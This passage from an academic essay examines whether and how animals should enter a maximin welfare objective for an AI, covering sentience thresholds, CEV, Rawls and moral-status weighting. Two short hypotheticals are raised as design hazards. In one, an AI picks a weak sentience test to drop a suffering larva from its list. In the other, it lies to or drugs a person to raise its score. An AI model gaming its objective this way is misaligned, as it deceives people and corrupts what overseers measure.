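and the expected minimum is about −59.999. Human B is the worst-off sentient being only if all 1,000 species feel nothing, so curing human B adds just 0.0017 to the score. A measure that raised the sufferer in every species by one unit would add almost 1. Worst-off domination is back, although every single candidate is 99 percent likely to feel nothing.

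When the levels tie, helping one species alone is worth even less than curing human B, so the AI would look for measures that help all the sufferers at once, as with the million larvae. If one species is slightly lower than the rest, a benefit small enough to leave it lowest counts about 230 times as much per unit as a benefit to human B.

The weighted minimum goes wrong in the opposite direction. It scores each of these animals at −0.6 and so favors curing human B, even though some animal is almost certainly at −60. That is unlikely to satisfy someone who wants to help the worst-off sentient being, whoever it is.

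But the chances are not independent, because they rest largely on the same theories of consciousness. Birch sets out a range of theories that deserve to be taken seriously. The most restrictive says that sentience requires a part of the prefrontal cortex that is highly developed in primates. The most inclusive requires only a midbrain, or any structure that does the same job, which makes insects serious candidates. Sebo makes a similar point about more extreme theories, some of which imply that only a few kinds of being are conscious, while panpsychist theories imply that all of them are. If an inclusive theory is true, many of the species whose sentience is in doubt are sentient together.

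In the extreme case, all 1,000 species are sentient if a theory with a 1 percent probability is true, and otherwise none is. Each species still has a 1 percent chance of being sentient, but the chance that at least one is sentient is also 1 percent. The expected minimum is −40.2, and the AI cures human B. In an intermediate case, the inclusive theory has a 10 percent probability, and if it is true, each species independently has a 10 percent chance of being sentient. The probability that at least one species is sentient is then almost exactly 10 percent, and the expected minimum is about −42. Adding more species can't raise that probability above 10 percent, because they all depend on the same theory.

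So correlation limits the argument from many species, by an amount that depends on how likely the inclusive theories are. If those theories had a 1 percent probability and implied that all the doubtful species are sentient, a unit for human B would count 99 times as much as a unit for all the sufferers in those species together. At 50 percent, the two would count equally. One percent looks too low for insects. In Asterisk's *The case for insect consciousness*, a philosopher reports becoming less confident, after more study, in any theory that would rule insects out. This reasoning doesn't apply to other mammals, because hardly anyone doubts that a rat is sentient, so if a rat can fare worse than any human, weighting by the probability of sentience will not make humans the worst off again.

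### Counting every being above a line

Birch sorts beings by the state of the evidence rather than by probability of sentience. A being is a "sentience candidate" if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough to help them identify welfare risks and design precautions. A being that falls short of this is an "investigation priority" if further research could plausibly make it a candidate and human activity affects it in ways that might then call for precautions. Birch's candidates include all adult vertebrates, octopuses, crabs, lobsters and adult insects. Insect larvae, spiders, snails and nematodes are investigation priorities, and plants and single-celled organisms are neither.

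A designer who listed only Birch's candidates would therefore leave out the dying larva, and the AI would cure human B. Birch doesn't list larvae because there is too little evidence that they are sentient. Some researchers compare the central complex, a structure in the adult insect brain, to the vertebrate midbrain. In fruit flies, the central complex is still immature in the last larval stage. Birch adds that larvae close to metamorphosis are more likely to be sentient than younger ones. But if the AI counted only listed candidates, an insect would count for nothing until it became an adult, and could then be the only individual that mattered.

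Birch gives no number for a "realistic possibility". UK officials use a scale that reserves the phrase for probabilities of at least 40 percent, but Birch considers that requirement unwarranted. More importantly, candidature only starts a discussion about which precautions are proportionate. A proportionate precaution has to be permissible in principle, do enough about the risk, impose no more burden than is reasonably necessary, and be consistent with how people treat other risks. Birch doubts that a ban on driving or pesticides would meet these conditions, and suggests that even if dust mites became candidates, people might find nothing proportionate to do for them. W(x) contains no test of proportionality, so a designer who copies Birch's candidates into S adopts the low bar for entry without the test that made it reasonable.

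Sebo argues in *The moral circle* (2025) that any being with a non-negligible chance of mattering morally deserves consideration. According to a review by WellBeing International, the book sets that threshold at roughly one in a thousand. *Moral consideration for AI systems by 2030* (2023), which Sebo co-wrote, uses the same figure, but only for the sake of argument, as a concession to sceptics, so Sebo's own threshold may well be lower. The larva, at 0.3, is far above one in a thousand.

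Giving a being moral consideration doesn't require giving its welfare full weight. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, point out that Sebo stays neutral between assuming that a possible harm will happen and multiplying the harm by its probability. A maximin designer has to choose between these methods, because the larva is the worst-off if its level is counted as −60, but human B is the worst-off if the larva's level is multiplied by its probability to give −18.

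### The jump at the line

Suppose the designer counts every being above the cut-off in full and excludes every being below it. The larva is counted if the cut-off is 0.25 and excluded if it is 0.35. The table shows what each treatment adds to total welfare and to W.

| Cut-off | Easing the larva: total | Curing human B: total | Easing the larva: W | Curing human B: W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 40 | 1 | 0 |
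| 0.35 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

An AI that adds up welfare cures human B under either cut-off, because 40 units outweigh the larva's 1. A maximin AI switches from one patient to the other when the cut-off changes, even though the patients and the evidence are the same. Under each cut-off, it assigns no value to helping the patient it neglects.

A cut-off can also reverse the ranking under a sum if enough doubtful beings are involved. If the choice were between curing human B and helping 41 larvae by one unit each, the sum would favour the larvae with a cut-off of 0.25 and human B with a cut-off of 0.35. This reversal takes 41 larvae under a sum but only one under maximin. A utilitarian can also avoid the abrupt change by multiplying welfare by the probability of sentience, but this step gives the wrong results under maximin.

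The thousand doubtful species are a problem for both high and low cut-offs. Each has a 1 percent chance of being sentient, so with a cut-off of 0.25 the AI ignores them all, even if it is nearly certain that at least one is suffering. With Sebo's cut-off of one in a thousand, they all count, and the AI devotes itself to whichever species seems to fare worst, although that species is 99 percent likely to feel nothing.

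This weakens a common argument for setting a low threshold for sentience. Birch, quoted by Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, argues that treating sentient beings as unfeeling tends to do terrible harm, often much more than treating unfeeling beings as sentient. That is plausible if the second mistake leads only to some unnecessary precautions on a lobster boat. Under maximin, however, one unfeeling thing that the AI believes to be at −61 would get all the resources the AI could usefully give it, leaving less for every being that does suffer. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong note that caution can equally mean avoiding harm to humans until the evidence for insect sentience is stronger. Since either mistake could do great harm, a designer can't choose a threshold just by deciding to err on the side of caution.

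### Who sets the line, and how it can move

Where the line falls depends partly on how much researchers have studied each animal. A designer who required five of the eight criteria would include flies and cockroaches but not ants. Crickets would have been added in May 2026 because of an experiment with 80 insects. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong observe that some of Birch's investigation priorities may be just as sentient as the candidates, only less studied. Veit and Huebner (2026), in *Drawing the Boundaries of Animal Sentience*, question whether nature contains a clear line between sentient and nonsentient beings. If it doesn't, the designer can't find out where to draw one through more research.

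Governments have not settled the matter either. In 2022 the UK legally recognised octopuses, crabs and lobsters as sentient, but not insects, although The Biologist's *Six-legged suffering* notes that flies and cockroaches scored higher on the criteria for sentience than some of the animals the law covers. On 26 November 2026, 126 academics and professionals asked UK ministers for a clear process for reviewing such evidence. Veit (2026), one of the signatories, says in the post *Breaking News* that no established process determines when evidence about insects should lead to a formal review.

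Birch proposes citizens' panels, ideally with at least 150 members, in which experts answer factual questions and the public decides which risks are acceptable. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt that panels could master the science or discuss more than a few options, which would give great power to whoever chose the options. They also expect panels to favour humans. They calculate that if each species had representatives in proportion to its population, likelihood of sentience and degree of sentience, insects would have about a hundred for every human one, even if they were only 10 percent likely to be sentient and had a millionth of human sentience. A panel that knew it was deciding which beings a maximin AI should count would have a further reason to exclude insects, since including them could leave humans with almost nothing, and it would probably vote on those consequences rather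 than on the evidence of sentience.

Companies also have an interest in where the line is drawn. Birch warns against industries deliberately cultivating "pockets of ignorance" about whether their animals can suffer, and would make insect farms pay for the research. Anima International would let more capable future AIs settle questions such as how much a shrimp matters. It also doubts that current training methods can give an AI precise moral weights, and thinks they convey something closer to binary. A designer who wants probability weights may therefore get something like a threshold.

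Letting the AI decide which beings count is risky if its own score depends on the answer. With a cut-off of 0.25, W is −60 with the larva on the list and −40 with it off. The AI can get the larva off the list without falsifying anything, by choosing a weak test. Suppose a test detects sentience in only a quarter of the beings that have it and never gives a false alarm. It has a 7.5 percent chance of proving the larva sentient. Otherwise the larva's probability of sentience falls from 0.3 to about 0.24, and the AI may ignore the larva. An insect farmer could use the same test. An advocate for the larva, facing a cut-off of 0.35, could choose a test that never misses sentience but gives a false alarm for three quarters of beings without it. That test has an 82.5 percent chance of a positive result, which would raise the larva's probability to 0.36 and put it on the list.

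People could also manufacture a candidate. Birch describes a "gaming problem", in which AI systems may learn to show the signs that people use as criteria for sentience, and recommends discounting any sign that a system may have gamed. A maximin objective makes this kind of fraud unusually rewarding because it takes only one program. Someone who built a program that met the criteria and appeared to be in worse agony than any animal could direct the AI's resources to it.

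## Leaving animals off the list and counting them through human concern

If S contains only humans, a dying larva cannot determine the value of a maximin objective, and the designer doesn't have to set a threshold of sentience or estimate how badly an insect can suffer. Animals still count indirectly, because many people care about them, and a person who grieves over a dying larva is worse off for it.

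Espinosa and Treich (2025), in *Fairness Judgments About Animals*, write a person's welfare as the sum of two parts. With their formula, and only humans on the list, the maximin objective becomes

W(x) = min over humans i of (v_i + sum over animals j of α_ij × u_j)

Here v_i is how well person i's own life goes, leaving animals aside, u_j is the welfare of animal j, and α_ij is how much i cares about j. Suppose α is 0.1 for human B's concern for the larva, and human B's welfare of −40 already includes this concern. The larva's welfare of −60 then contributes −6 to human B's welfare, and the illness contributes −34. Raising the larva's welfare from −60 to −59 would raise human B's by 0.1, while curing the illness would raise it by 34, so the AI cures human B.

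Under maximin, the larva counts only through the concern of human B, the worst-off person in the world, who is probably in too much pain to think about insects. Human A's love of insects, however strong, has no effect on W as long as human A is better off than human B. If the AI added up human welfare instead, everyone's concern for the larva would count.

### Why Rawls left animals out

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls holds that we owe justice to moral persons, meaning beings who can have a conception of their own good and a sense of justice. Animals lack a sense of justice, so we don't owe them strict justice. But Rawls still thought that cruelty to animals is wrong, that wiping out a species can be a great evil, and that animals' capacity for pleasure and pain gives us "duties of compassion and humanity". He placed these duties outside the social contract and saw no natural way to extend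 it to cover them. A designer who deletes animals from S without adding any duty of compassion follows Rawls on justice but leaves out the duties he thought we have to animals.

The legal scholar Matthew Adler, who works on formulas that rank outcomes by individual welfare, also restricts them to persons. For Adler, fairness concerns persons' claims to the outcomes in which they fare better. But "persons" might not mean the same as "humans", since it could include chimpanzees and exclude newborn babies. Rawls includes babies because they have the potential to develop a sense of justice, but admits that people who will never have one present a difficulty.

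Donald VanDeVeer objected in 1979 that Rawls's veil of ignorance undermines the exclusion of animals. The veil is meant to stop people from choosing principles that favour themselves, but the choosers still know that they will be human, so they can favour humans. VanDeVeer would tell them only that they will be sentient. Mark Rowlands developed the argument in the 1990s from Rawls's claim that nobody deserves their natural talents. If the veil must hide undeserved advantages, it must also hide whether the choosers will be rational, because nobody earns rationality. The choosers have to be rational to choose principles, but they can choose them for beings who aren't.

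Choosers behind this wider veil who followed the maximin rule would try to improve the worst position any sentient being could occupy, so they would choose W(x) with animals on the list. If they instead assumed an equal chance of being any sentient being, as Harsanyi did for humans, they would expect to be an ant or a worm and would want high average welfare.

Peter Carruthers replied that contract theories are supposed to explain where moral standing comes from, which is rules that rational agents could agree on. Telling those agents that they may turn out to be mice already assumes that mice have standing. Others doubt that the wider veil makes sense, since it's unclear that any of us could have been a mouse. Rowlands treats the veil as a way to test principles for bias, which doesn't require that anyone could have been a mouse. Robert Garner wants justice for animals but thinks attempts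 to derive it from Rawls fail, because Rawls's principles are for people who can cooperate and keep to an agreement.

These replies may well be right about Rawls, but they don't help the designer of an AI much, because the designer isn't dividing the benefits of cooperation among those who produced them. A person with very advanced dementia will never keep an agreement again, yet nobody proposes to take that person off the list. Someone who includes this person but leaves out a pig needs a reason other than reciprocity.

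### What humans would want on reflection

In AI alignment, animals could be included indirectly through "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 as the goal of a superintelligent AI. The AI would work out what humans would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and it would act where those wishes agree. The calculation uses only the wishes of existing humans, but a larva would still benefit if better-informed humans would want to help it.

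This is more generous to animals than learning people's concern from what they buy. In *Animal welfare as a public good*, Espinosa and Treich (2024) model consumers who care about the animals they eat. Everyone who cares benefits from better farm conditions, no matter who pays for them, so each consumer has a reason to let others pay. As a result, conditions are too poor, and if the animals' lives aren't worth living, there are too many animals. An AI that inferred people's concern from their purchases would therefore underestimate it.

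Some philosophers think that CEV is still unfair to animals, and that the AI should extrapolate what all sentient beings would want. They compare CEV with a plan to extrapolate only the wishes of men, or only those of the chief executive whose company builds the AI. The rest of us would reject the chief executive plan even though the executive might, on reflection, want everybody to flourish, because we would have no other protection if the executive didn't.

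Animals are probably in a worse position under CEV than we would be under the chief executive, because people tend to care more about those who resemble them. Espinosa and Treich note that humans kill about 80 billion land animals a year for food. A superintelligent AI could also carry out human wishes on a much larger scale. People who love nature might ask it to fill other planets with wildlife, or to run ecosystem simulations so detailed that the simulated animals feel pain. Either could create far more suffering than has ever existed on Earth.

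One objection is that the argument is circular, because only someone who already thinks animals matter will mind leaving them out. That is true, but the argument is aimed at people who think animals matter and still want only human wishes to count. Another objection, based on bargaining, is that people who build an AI have a practical reason to include other people, who might otherwise resist or race to build their own AI, but no such reason to include mice, which can do neither. The same reasoning would also leave out babies and anyone else too weak to be a threat, unless somebody stronger spoke for them.

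A harder objection to answer involves an enormous alien civilisation whose members each mildly dislike the existence of humans. If the AI adds up everyone's wishes and there are enough aliens, their mild dislike outweighs our wish to live. Defenders reply that any scheme that merges everyone's wishes has this problem, since under ordinary CEV a large majority of humans could also outweigh a small minority's wish to live. They also hope that, with enough reflection and a clever enough AI, most conflicts could be avoided.

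Some conflicts between humans and animals surely can't be resolved. The guinea worm burrows through human flesh for months, then causes agonising pain that drives its victim to water, where it releases its young. If the worm is sentient and wants to live this way, the AI can't satisfy both it and its host. Under maximin, the AI would have to serve whichever was worse off. Even supporters of including animals in the objective claim only that there are strong reasons to do so, which other reasons might outweigh.

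### The argument from ants

The usual reason for falling back on counting animals only through human concern is that there are so many of them. If the AI adds up welfare and counts an ant as much as a human, ants will far outweigh humans in the total. The land and food that support one person could instead support millions of ants, so the AI would have a reason to replace people with ants, and then ants with something smaller.

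Giving more weight to bigger brains barely reduces ants' total weight relative to humans' if the weights grow slowly with brain size. A human brain has about 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons, and an ant's has about 10^8. Weighting individuals by the base-10 logarithm of that number gives a human 14 and an ant 8, so ants together still outweigh humans by more than a million to one.

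Weights proportional to the resources that each animal needs would remove the AI's reason to prefer small animals. Under these weights, a rich society that spent a million dollars a year on each person would spend about ten cents on each ant. The only moral argument for these weights, however, is that they prevent a bad result. They also don't settle what the AI should do about predators. An antelope and a lion would have roughly similar weights, and the antelope has a strong preference against being eaten, so the AI would have to find the lion something else to eat, and do the same for predators too small to see. Without hunger, disease and predation, every population would grow rapidly unless the AI supplied birth control for millions of species.

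Some people who tried to design a maximin objective that counts animals directly have abandoned it as impractical without extremely advanced technology. They rely instead on the moral worth that humans give to animals, most of which goes to large, furry, photogenic ones.

This is a good argument against adding up welfare with equal weights, but much of it fails against maximin. W doesn't rise with the number of ants, so they can't outweigh people, and on a fixed list the AI has no reason to replace people with them. The problem of predators still applies and is worse under maximin, because an antelope being eaten alive may well be the worst off on the list. A maximin designer who counts animals only through human concern is therefore setting aside a few animals that suffer terribly, which is less comfortable than refusing to let ants outweigh people.

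### What AI developers have written

A company can count animals directly without putting them on a maximin list. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, includes the welfare of nonhuman beings that matter morally among the many things for Claude to weigh when an action might do harm, along with privacy and the rule of law. This is direct inclusion because an animal's suffering counts even if no human minds it, but whoever is worst off gets no absolute priority.

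*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI should actively support "human and ecological flourishing" as well as avoid harm. The paper is research rather than company policy, though its authors include people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. It describes only human flourishing in detail, with elements such as meaning, character and close relationships, and says users should decide what flourishing means for them, which animals can't do. Ecological flourishing doesn't ensure that individual animals do well either, since nearly all the young fish in a healthy stream die within weeks. The paper also warns against treating well-being as a single objective to maximise, so neither document supports a maximin AI, with or without animals.

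### When people care about animals to different degrees

Leaving animals off the list still creates a problem for egalitarians, because humans disagree about how much animals matter. In *Fair Social Ordering, Egalitarianism, and Animal Welfare*, Fleurbaey and Van der Linden (2021) study an economy in which each human consumes one private good, which we can think of as money, and everyone shares one public good, the welfare of other species. They prove that a social evaluator cannot both be egalitarian among humans and always respect their unanimous preferences.

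An invented example shows how the conflict arises. A vegetarian and a farmer have 50 units of money each. The vegetarian would pay up to 40 for a reform that improves the lives of wild animals, and the farmer would pay up to 10. The evaluator accepts any change that both prefer. When animal welfare stays the same, the evaluator also accepts any change that raises the smaller of their two amounts of money, as maximin applied to money would.

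| Step | Animals | Vegetarian | Farmer | Why the evaluator accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Badly off | 50 | 50 | |
| 1. Reform; they pay 39 and 9 | Better off | 11 | 41 | Both prefer it |
| 2. Farmer loses 29, vegetarian gains 1 | Better off | 12 | 12 | The lowest amount rises |
| 3. Reform undone; they receive 41 and 11 | Badly off | 53 | 23 | Both prefer it |
| 4. Vegetarian loses 29, farmer gains 1 | Badly off | 24 | 24 | The lowest amount rises |

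Each step counts as an improvement, so the end should be better than the start. But the animals are exactly where they began, and both people have 24 instead of 50. Both people prefer the start, so the evaluator's rankings conflict either with that unanimous preference or with each other.

The two redistributions in the example waste 28 units each, which only someone who gives absolute priority to the poorest would accept. But milder egalitarians face the same kind of conflict. Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003), in *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian*, had already shown that it arises even when transfers lose nothing and go from someone with at least as much of every good to someone with less. There is no conflict if everyone has the same preferences, but very small differences in preferences are enough to create one.

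Fleurbaey and Van der Linden suggest respecting unanimous preferences only when doing so doesn't make other species worse off. In the example, this blocks step 3, because undoing the reform would make the animals worse off. The evaluator stops after step 2, with the reform in place and 12 units of money each.

The farmer has then given up 38 units for a reform worth 10 to him or her, while the vegetarian has given up the same amount for a reform worth 40 and is content. The same reasoning would have favoured the reform even if each had given up 39, because it depends on how much the vegetarian would be willing to give up. Fleurbaey and Van der Linden describe this as a form of dictatorship by the humans with the strongest preference for the welfare of other species.

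The dictator can be a composite of several people's preferences. In an appendix, Fleurbaey and Van der Linden (2020) rank preferences as more or less "speciesist", depending on how much money someone would give up for the sake of other species. One person may care most about animals when money is short and another when it is plentiful. They show how to combine such preferences into a single one that follows whoever cares most at each point. If anyone has the most extreme preference in favour of animals, that preference alone becomes the standard.

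Whether this affects a maximin AI depends on what u_i measures. If u_i is welfare and includes everything a person cares about, W always rises when everyone becomes better off, so maximin can't conflict with unanimity in this way. Suppose the reform adds 40 to the vegetarian's welfare and 10 to the farmer's, and each unit of money adds one. After step 1, both have a welfare of 51. Step 2 would reduce the farmer's to 22, so the AI rejects it and the chain doesn't continue.

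The theorem does apply to a designer who uses money or other resources instead, as Rawls did with primary goods. So the designer has to choose between a measure that is easy to observe and one that keeps the AI from overriding what everybody wants.

### Whom human concern leaves unprotected

Counting animals only through human concern keeps them from dominating the objective in their own right. The worst-off individual is then always a human, whose welfare people can at least ask about. But the AI may still devote all its resources to one person who can hardly benefit, as Arrow and Harsanyi feared.

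This approach protects animals only weakly. If the AI could raise human B's welfare by one unit by burning a million mice alive, it would do so unless human B cared enough about mice, or the news would upset someone else enough to leave them worse off than human B. Nobody grieves for a fish in an unexplored part of the ocean, and few people grieve for a wasp. A captive panda would be much better protected than the wasp, even if it suffered less.

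If welfare is a matter of experience, the AI can also relieve a person's distress about an animal without helping the animal. In the example, 6 units of human B's suffering come from concern for the larva. The AI could remove them by restoring the larva to neutral, by lying to human B that the larva had recovered, or by giving human B a drug that dulls concern for insects. All three raise W equally, and the first is probably the most difficult. If welfare depends on whether people get what they want, the lie no longer works, because human B wanted the larva to recover. The drug might still work, since it changes what human B wants.

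CEV avoids some of this, because it asks what people would want if they knew the facts. But informed people might want animals on the list. In Espinosa and Treich's survey of 1,526 people in France, 93 percent wanted public decisions to count animal suffering directly. At most 7 percent chose the answer that counted only the distress animal suffering causes to humans, or wanted to ignore animal suffering altogether. Most respondents wanted equal suffering to count at least as much in animals as in humans, and almost 80 percent wanted it to count equally in wild and captive animals.

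The respondents were much less enthusiastic about equality among animals. The survey described a policy that would make the least happy animals happier and the happiest slightly less happy, with a small rise in total happiness. Only 38 percent found it desirable, while 49 percent found it neither desirable nor undesirable. An AI that followed these answers would put animals back on the list but would have little reason to use maximin once they were there.

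## Adjusting for moral status or for capacity

A designer who includes animals in the maximin objective can still change how the AI scores their welfare. Rethink Priorities distinguishes two ways one kind of animal might matter more than another. It might have a greater capacity for welfare, so that its life can go better or worse than the other's can, or it might have a higher moral status, so that the same amount of welfare counts for more. Some adjustments to maximin discount an animal's welfare because of its status, while others measure each being's welfare against its own capacity.

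### Kagan's case for a hierarchy

In *How to Count Animals, More or Less*, Shelly Kagan defends differences in moral status against unitarianism, the view that every being that counts morally has the same status. If a few people lived as well as most of us do and huge numbers of others lived at the level of a mouse, we would find that extremely objectionable. If mice have the same status as people, we ought to object just as strongly to the way things actually are, a conclusion Kagan finds impossible to take seriously.

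Unitarians can't easily reply that mice fare nearly as well as we do. According to Crummett, Kagan argues that unitarians need the difference in welfare to explain why we should save a person's life before a mouse's.

Kagan lets the strength of a being's claim to a fair distribution depend on its moral status. Animals have some claim, Kagan argues, because if distribution matters among people, it is hard to see why it should be irrelevant for animals. One version gives each kind of being a baseline, a level at which its life is good enough, and sets the baseline lower for a mouse than for a person. A mouse above its baseline therefore has no complaint, even at a level where a person would have one, and a mouse below its baseline has a smaller complaint than a person at the same level.

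Kagan holds that status depends mainly on psychological capacities. He counts capacities that an individual could still develop, which raises the status of a newborn baby, and capacities that the individual could have had, which raises the status of somebody with severe brain damage. He also suggests limiting the hierarchy to perhaps five or six levels, because people would find finer distinctions too hard to use. All ordinary adults would then share a level.

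### Elves and Greenland sharks

Crummett argues that reasoning of this kind also undermines the hierarchy. The long-lived elves of fantasy fiction have roughly human minds, so Kagan has to give them roughly human status. An elven philosopher could reason that if humans had the same status, elves would have to put human interests far ahead of their own. Since that is absurd, humans must have a lower status. This conclusion is clearly wrong, so the argument must be flawed.

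Greenland sharks and mice provide a real example. The sharks live for an estimated three to five hundred years, and the mice for a year or two. Crummett assumes that the two have similar mental capacities, and says another pair of species could be used if they don't. On that assumption, the sharks may be hundreds of times as well off as the mice while having the same moral status. Yet suppose a zookeeper could improve either the sharks' habitat or the mice's, and the sharks would benefit much more. Few people would see the mice's short lives as a strong reason to choose the mice.

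A defender of the hierarchy could say that the mice have a claim to a fair share, but a very weak one because of their low status. Crummett doubts this, because the intense suffering of a mouse still seems fairly serious, and it is unclear why low status should weaken that claim so much more than it weakens the importance of suffering.

Crummett explains both cases by saying that we tend to object less to inequalities with natural causes. A gap in life expectancy between rich and poor people troubles us more than one between people with good and bad genes. If elves lived longer only because society gave them resources that it denied to humans, we would object to that too.

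Political philosophers disagree about whether this attitude is justified. Luck egalitarians want to remove disadvantages that people can't control, including natural ones, while social egalitarians object to inequalities that come from or lead to oppression. Crummett's reply to Kagan works in either case. If the attitude is justified, a unitarian can use it to explain why the gap between people and mice is unobjectionable. If it isn't, our lack of concern about that gap, which Kagan's argument depends on, may be a mistake.

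A designer can't repair maximin by writing this attitude into the objective. An AI that ignored low welfare with natural causes would ignore the dying larva, but it would also ignore human B, whose painful illness is just as natural. The examples also involve creatures whose lives are going reasonably well and differ mainly in how much good they contain. Someone may feel no duty to give mice the lifespan of a shark and still think an animal in agony has an urgent claim to help.

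### Scoring from a baseline

Kagan's baselines are easier to use in a maximin objective. Suppose the AI subtracts each individual's baseline from its welfare level, and that the baselines, which are invented here, are 50 for a human, 2 for a mouse and 1 for a larva. Human A, at 80, scores 30, and the mouse, at 5, scores 3. Human B, at −40, scores −90, and the larva, at −60, scores −61. Human B is now worst off, so the AI cures human B.

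This method doesn't depend on where zero falls on the welfare scale, because adding 100 to every level and every baseline leaves the scores unchanged. The ranking does depend on how far apart the baselines are. Human B's welfare level is 20 units above the larva's, so Human B comes out worse off whenever the human baseline is more than 20 units above the larva's.

But choosing the baselines is hard. Crummett points out that our judgements about a good enough life depend on how long members of a species usually live. Long-lived elves would think someone who died at eighty had missed most of a decent life. Members of a species with our minds but much shorter lives would probably be satisfied with far less than we are. If baselines depend on mental capacities, as Kagan says, these judgements can't all be right, and it would be quite a coincidence if ours were correct.

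If the correct human baseline is very low, the method stops protecting humans. If it is 5 and the larva's baseline is between 0 and 5, human B scores −45 and the larva scores −60 or lower, so the AI goes back to helping the larva. With the higher human baseline of 50, a person at −12, who may have little more than a bad back, scores −62 and comes before any number of larvae dying at −60.

### Multiplying and dividing by status

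Kagan also discusses multiplying welfare by status. Suppose a human has a status of 1, a mouse 0.1 and a larva 0.05. The larva's welfare of −60 becomes −3 and human B's stays at −40, so the AI cures human B.

Above neutral, multiplication has the opposite effect. Suppose nobody is suffering, and the mouse and human B are both at 10. The mouse scores 1 after weighting, so it counts as the worst-off individual even though 10 is the highest welfare a mouse can have. Probability weights caused the same problem for the contented bee. Multiplication also makes the ceiling problem worse, because W can't rise above 1, when the limit with an unweighted mouse was 10.

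Dividing by status solves this problem, because the happy mouse then scores 100. But a mouse at −5 scores −50, which is worse than human B's −40, and the larva scores −1,200. Even a human at −100, the worst agony a person can feel, would count as far better off than the larva.

A designer could multiply negative levels by moral status and divide positive ones by it, so that lower status always makes a being look better off. The ranking would then depend on where the zero point is set. Suppose a mouse with status 0.1 is at −1 and a human with status 1 is at 1. The mouse scores −0.1 and the human 1, so the mouse is the worst-off. If the zero point were two units higher, the levels would be −3 and −1, the scores would be −0.3 and −1, and the human would be the worst-off. If it were two units lower, the levels would be 1 and 3, the scores would be 10 and 3, and the human would also be the worst-off.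 The mouse is the worst-off only if the zero point falls between the two or within about a quarter of a unit of one of them. Any scheme that multiplies or divides welfare therefore needs a very precise zero point, which plain maximin on a fixed list does not require.

A status weight also does not work as a compromise under maximin. In a utilitarian sum, a weight of 0.05 makes twenty units for a larva count as much as one for a human, so enough larvae can still outweigh a person. Under maximin, the weight affects only who ranks last. The AI helps the larva if the larva's weight is above two thirds, and human B if it is below. At 0.05, the larva can never score below −3, so every human at −4 has absolute priority over every dying larva.

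Lloyd (2021), in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, questions whether the same suffering should count for less in an animal than in a human. Kagan thinks that if a human and a mouse have equally painful toothaches, it is more important to spare the human. Lloyd agrees, but on the grounds that a toothache also makes it harder for the human to work and enjoy friends' company. To remove those other losses, Lloyd imagines a human and a dog who each stub a toe. The pain is equally bad for both, brief, unexpected and immediately forgotten. Lloyd thinks the two pains matter equally.

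Lloyd grants that a defender of the hierarchy could accept this judgement by using a different formula. If h is the amount of pain, m is the sufferer's status and ε is a small positive number, the badness of the pain could be

D = (1 + ε)^(m × h)

Status hardly affects D for a stubbed toe, where h is small, but affects it a great deal for severe pain. This could matter in a theory that adds up harms, but it doesn't change who is worst off. D rises exactly when m × h rises, so the individual with the highest D always has the highest m × h. Any formula that preserves this order gives the same worst-off individual as simple multiplication.

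The philosopher Delon objects that Kagan's hierarchy counts capacity for welfare twice, first in how much a being has at stake and again in how much its interests count. The mouse's narrow range, for example, already limits its suffering to −10, and a status of 0.1 reduces this to −1. A person with a slight headache at −2 would then take priority over a mouse in the worst pain it can feel.

Status weights also cause problems when comparing humans. Suppose human C has a severe cognitive impairment and is in agony at −60. If status depends on actual capacities and C's status is 0.1, C scores −6, and the AI treats human B first. Lloyd thinks no acceptable theory can give impaired people a much lower status than others.

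Basing status on species avoids this result, but Lloyd sees no good reason why the abilities of other members of one's species should matter so much. Suppose gene editing splits humanity into two species that can't interbreed and, by coincidence, all the children in one species have a severe impairment, while only a few in the other do. If status depends on what is typical of a species, two children with the same impairment have different statuses when they belong to different species. Kagan's appeal to the capacities that someone could have had avoids this problem, but Lloyd argues that these are so remote from the individual's actual capacities that it is hard to see why they should matter.

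### Measuring welfare against capacity

Peter Vallentyne responded to the Problematic Conclusion by comparing fortune instead of welfare. McMahan uses the same word in *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice* for how well an individual's life is going by the appropriate standard. A dog may be flourishing at a level of welfare that would be dreadfully low for an ordinary human adult. McMahan mentions a story that the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart would not move his cat from his favourite armchair because he pitied it for being a cat, but hardly anybody else thinks a healthy cat is unfortunate.

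A designer could write the idea as

fortune = (u − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

where u is the individual's welfare level, and the floor and ceiling are the lowest and highest levels it can have. Fortune runs from 0 to 1. Human A, at 80 on a scale from −100 to 100, scores 0.9, and human B scores 0.3. The mouse, at 5 on a scale from −10 to 10, scores 0.75. The larva, at the bottom of a scale from −60 to 60, scores 0.

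This removes the problem of contented animals. A mouse at its ceiling now scores 1, so it no longer limits what the AI can achieve for humans. A human at 10 scores only 0.55, so the AI has a reason to help that person even though the mouse has the same welfare.

The formula also works without a zero point or a comparison between human and animal pain. If the designer doubles all the numbers on the mouse's scale, its level, floor and ceiling all double and its fortune stays at 0.75. The designer only has to know where the mouse is within its own range. This is a considerable advantage, because we know little about how wide an animal's range is compared with ours.

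### Which capacities set the standard

Philosophers disagree about which range to use. The most popular standard is the species norm, under which a dog is fortunate if it does well for a dog. Morreale proposes a version that measures welfare against the potential typical of each species.

McMahan rejects the species norm using the example of an imaginary chimpanzee genetically engineered to have the mind of a ten-year-old child. Brain damage later reduces its mind to that of an ordinary chimpanzee, and it lives contentedly among other chimpanzees. It has clearly suffered a misfortune, but it is doing well by the standards of its species. If enhanced chimpanzees bred and became the majority, the norm would rise, and ordinary chimpanzees would count as unfortunate although nothing in their lives had changed.

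Using an individual's present capacities doesn't work either. McMahan imagines that a stroke leaves the philosopher Bertrand Russell with the welfare of a contented dog. If Russell is at 5 and his range has shrunk to that of the mouse, his fortune is 0.75, which would make him fairly fortunate. His fortune is only 0.525 when measured against his old range. McMahan therefore uses the highest capacities an individual has ever had. He also includes those it had the native potential to develop, because otherwise a baby whose brain damage prevented further development would not count as unfortunate.

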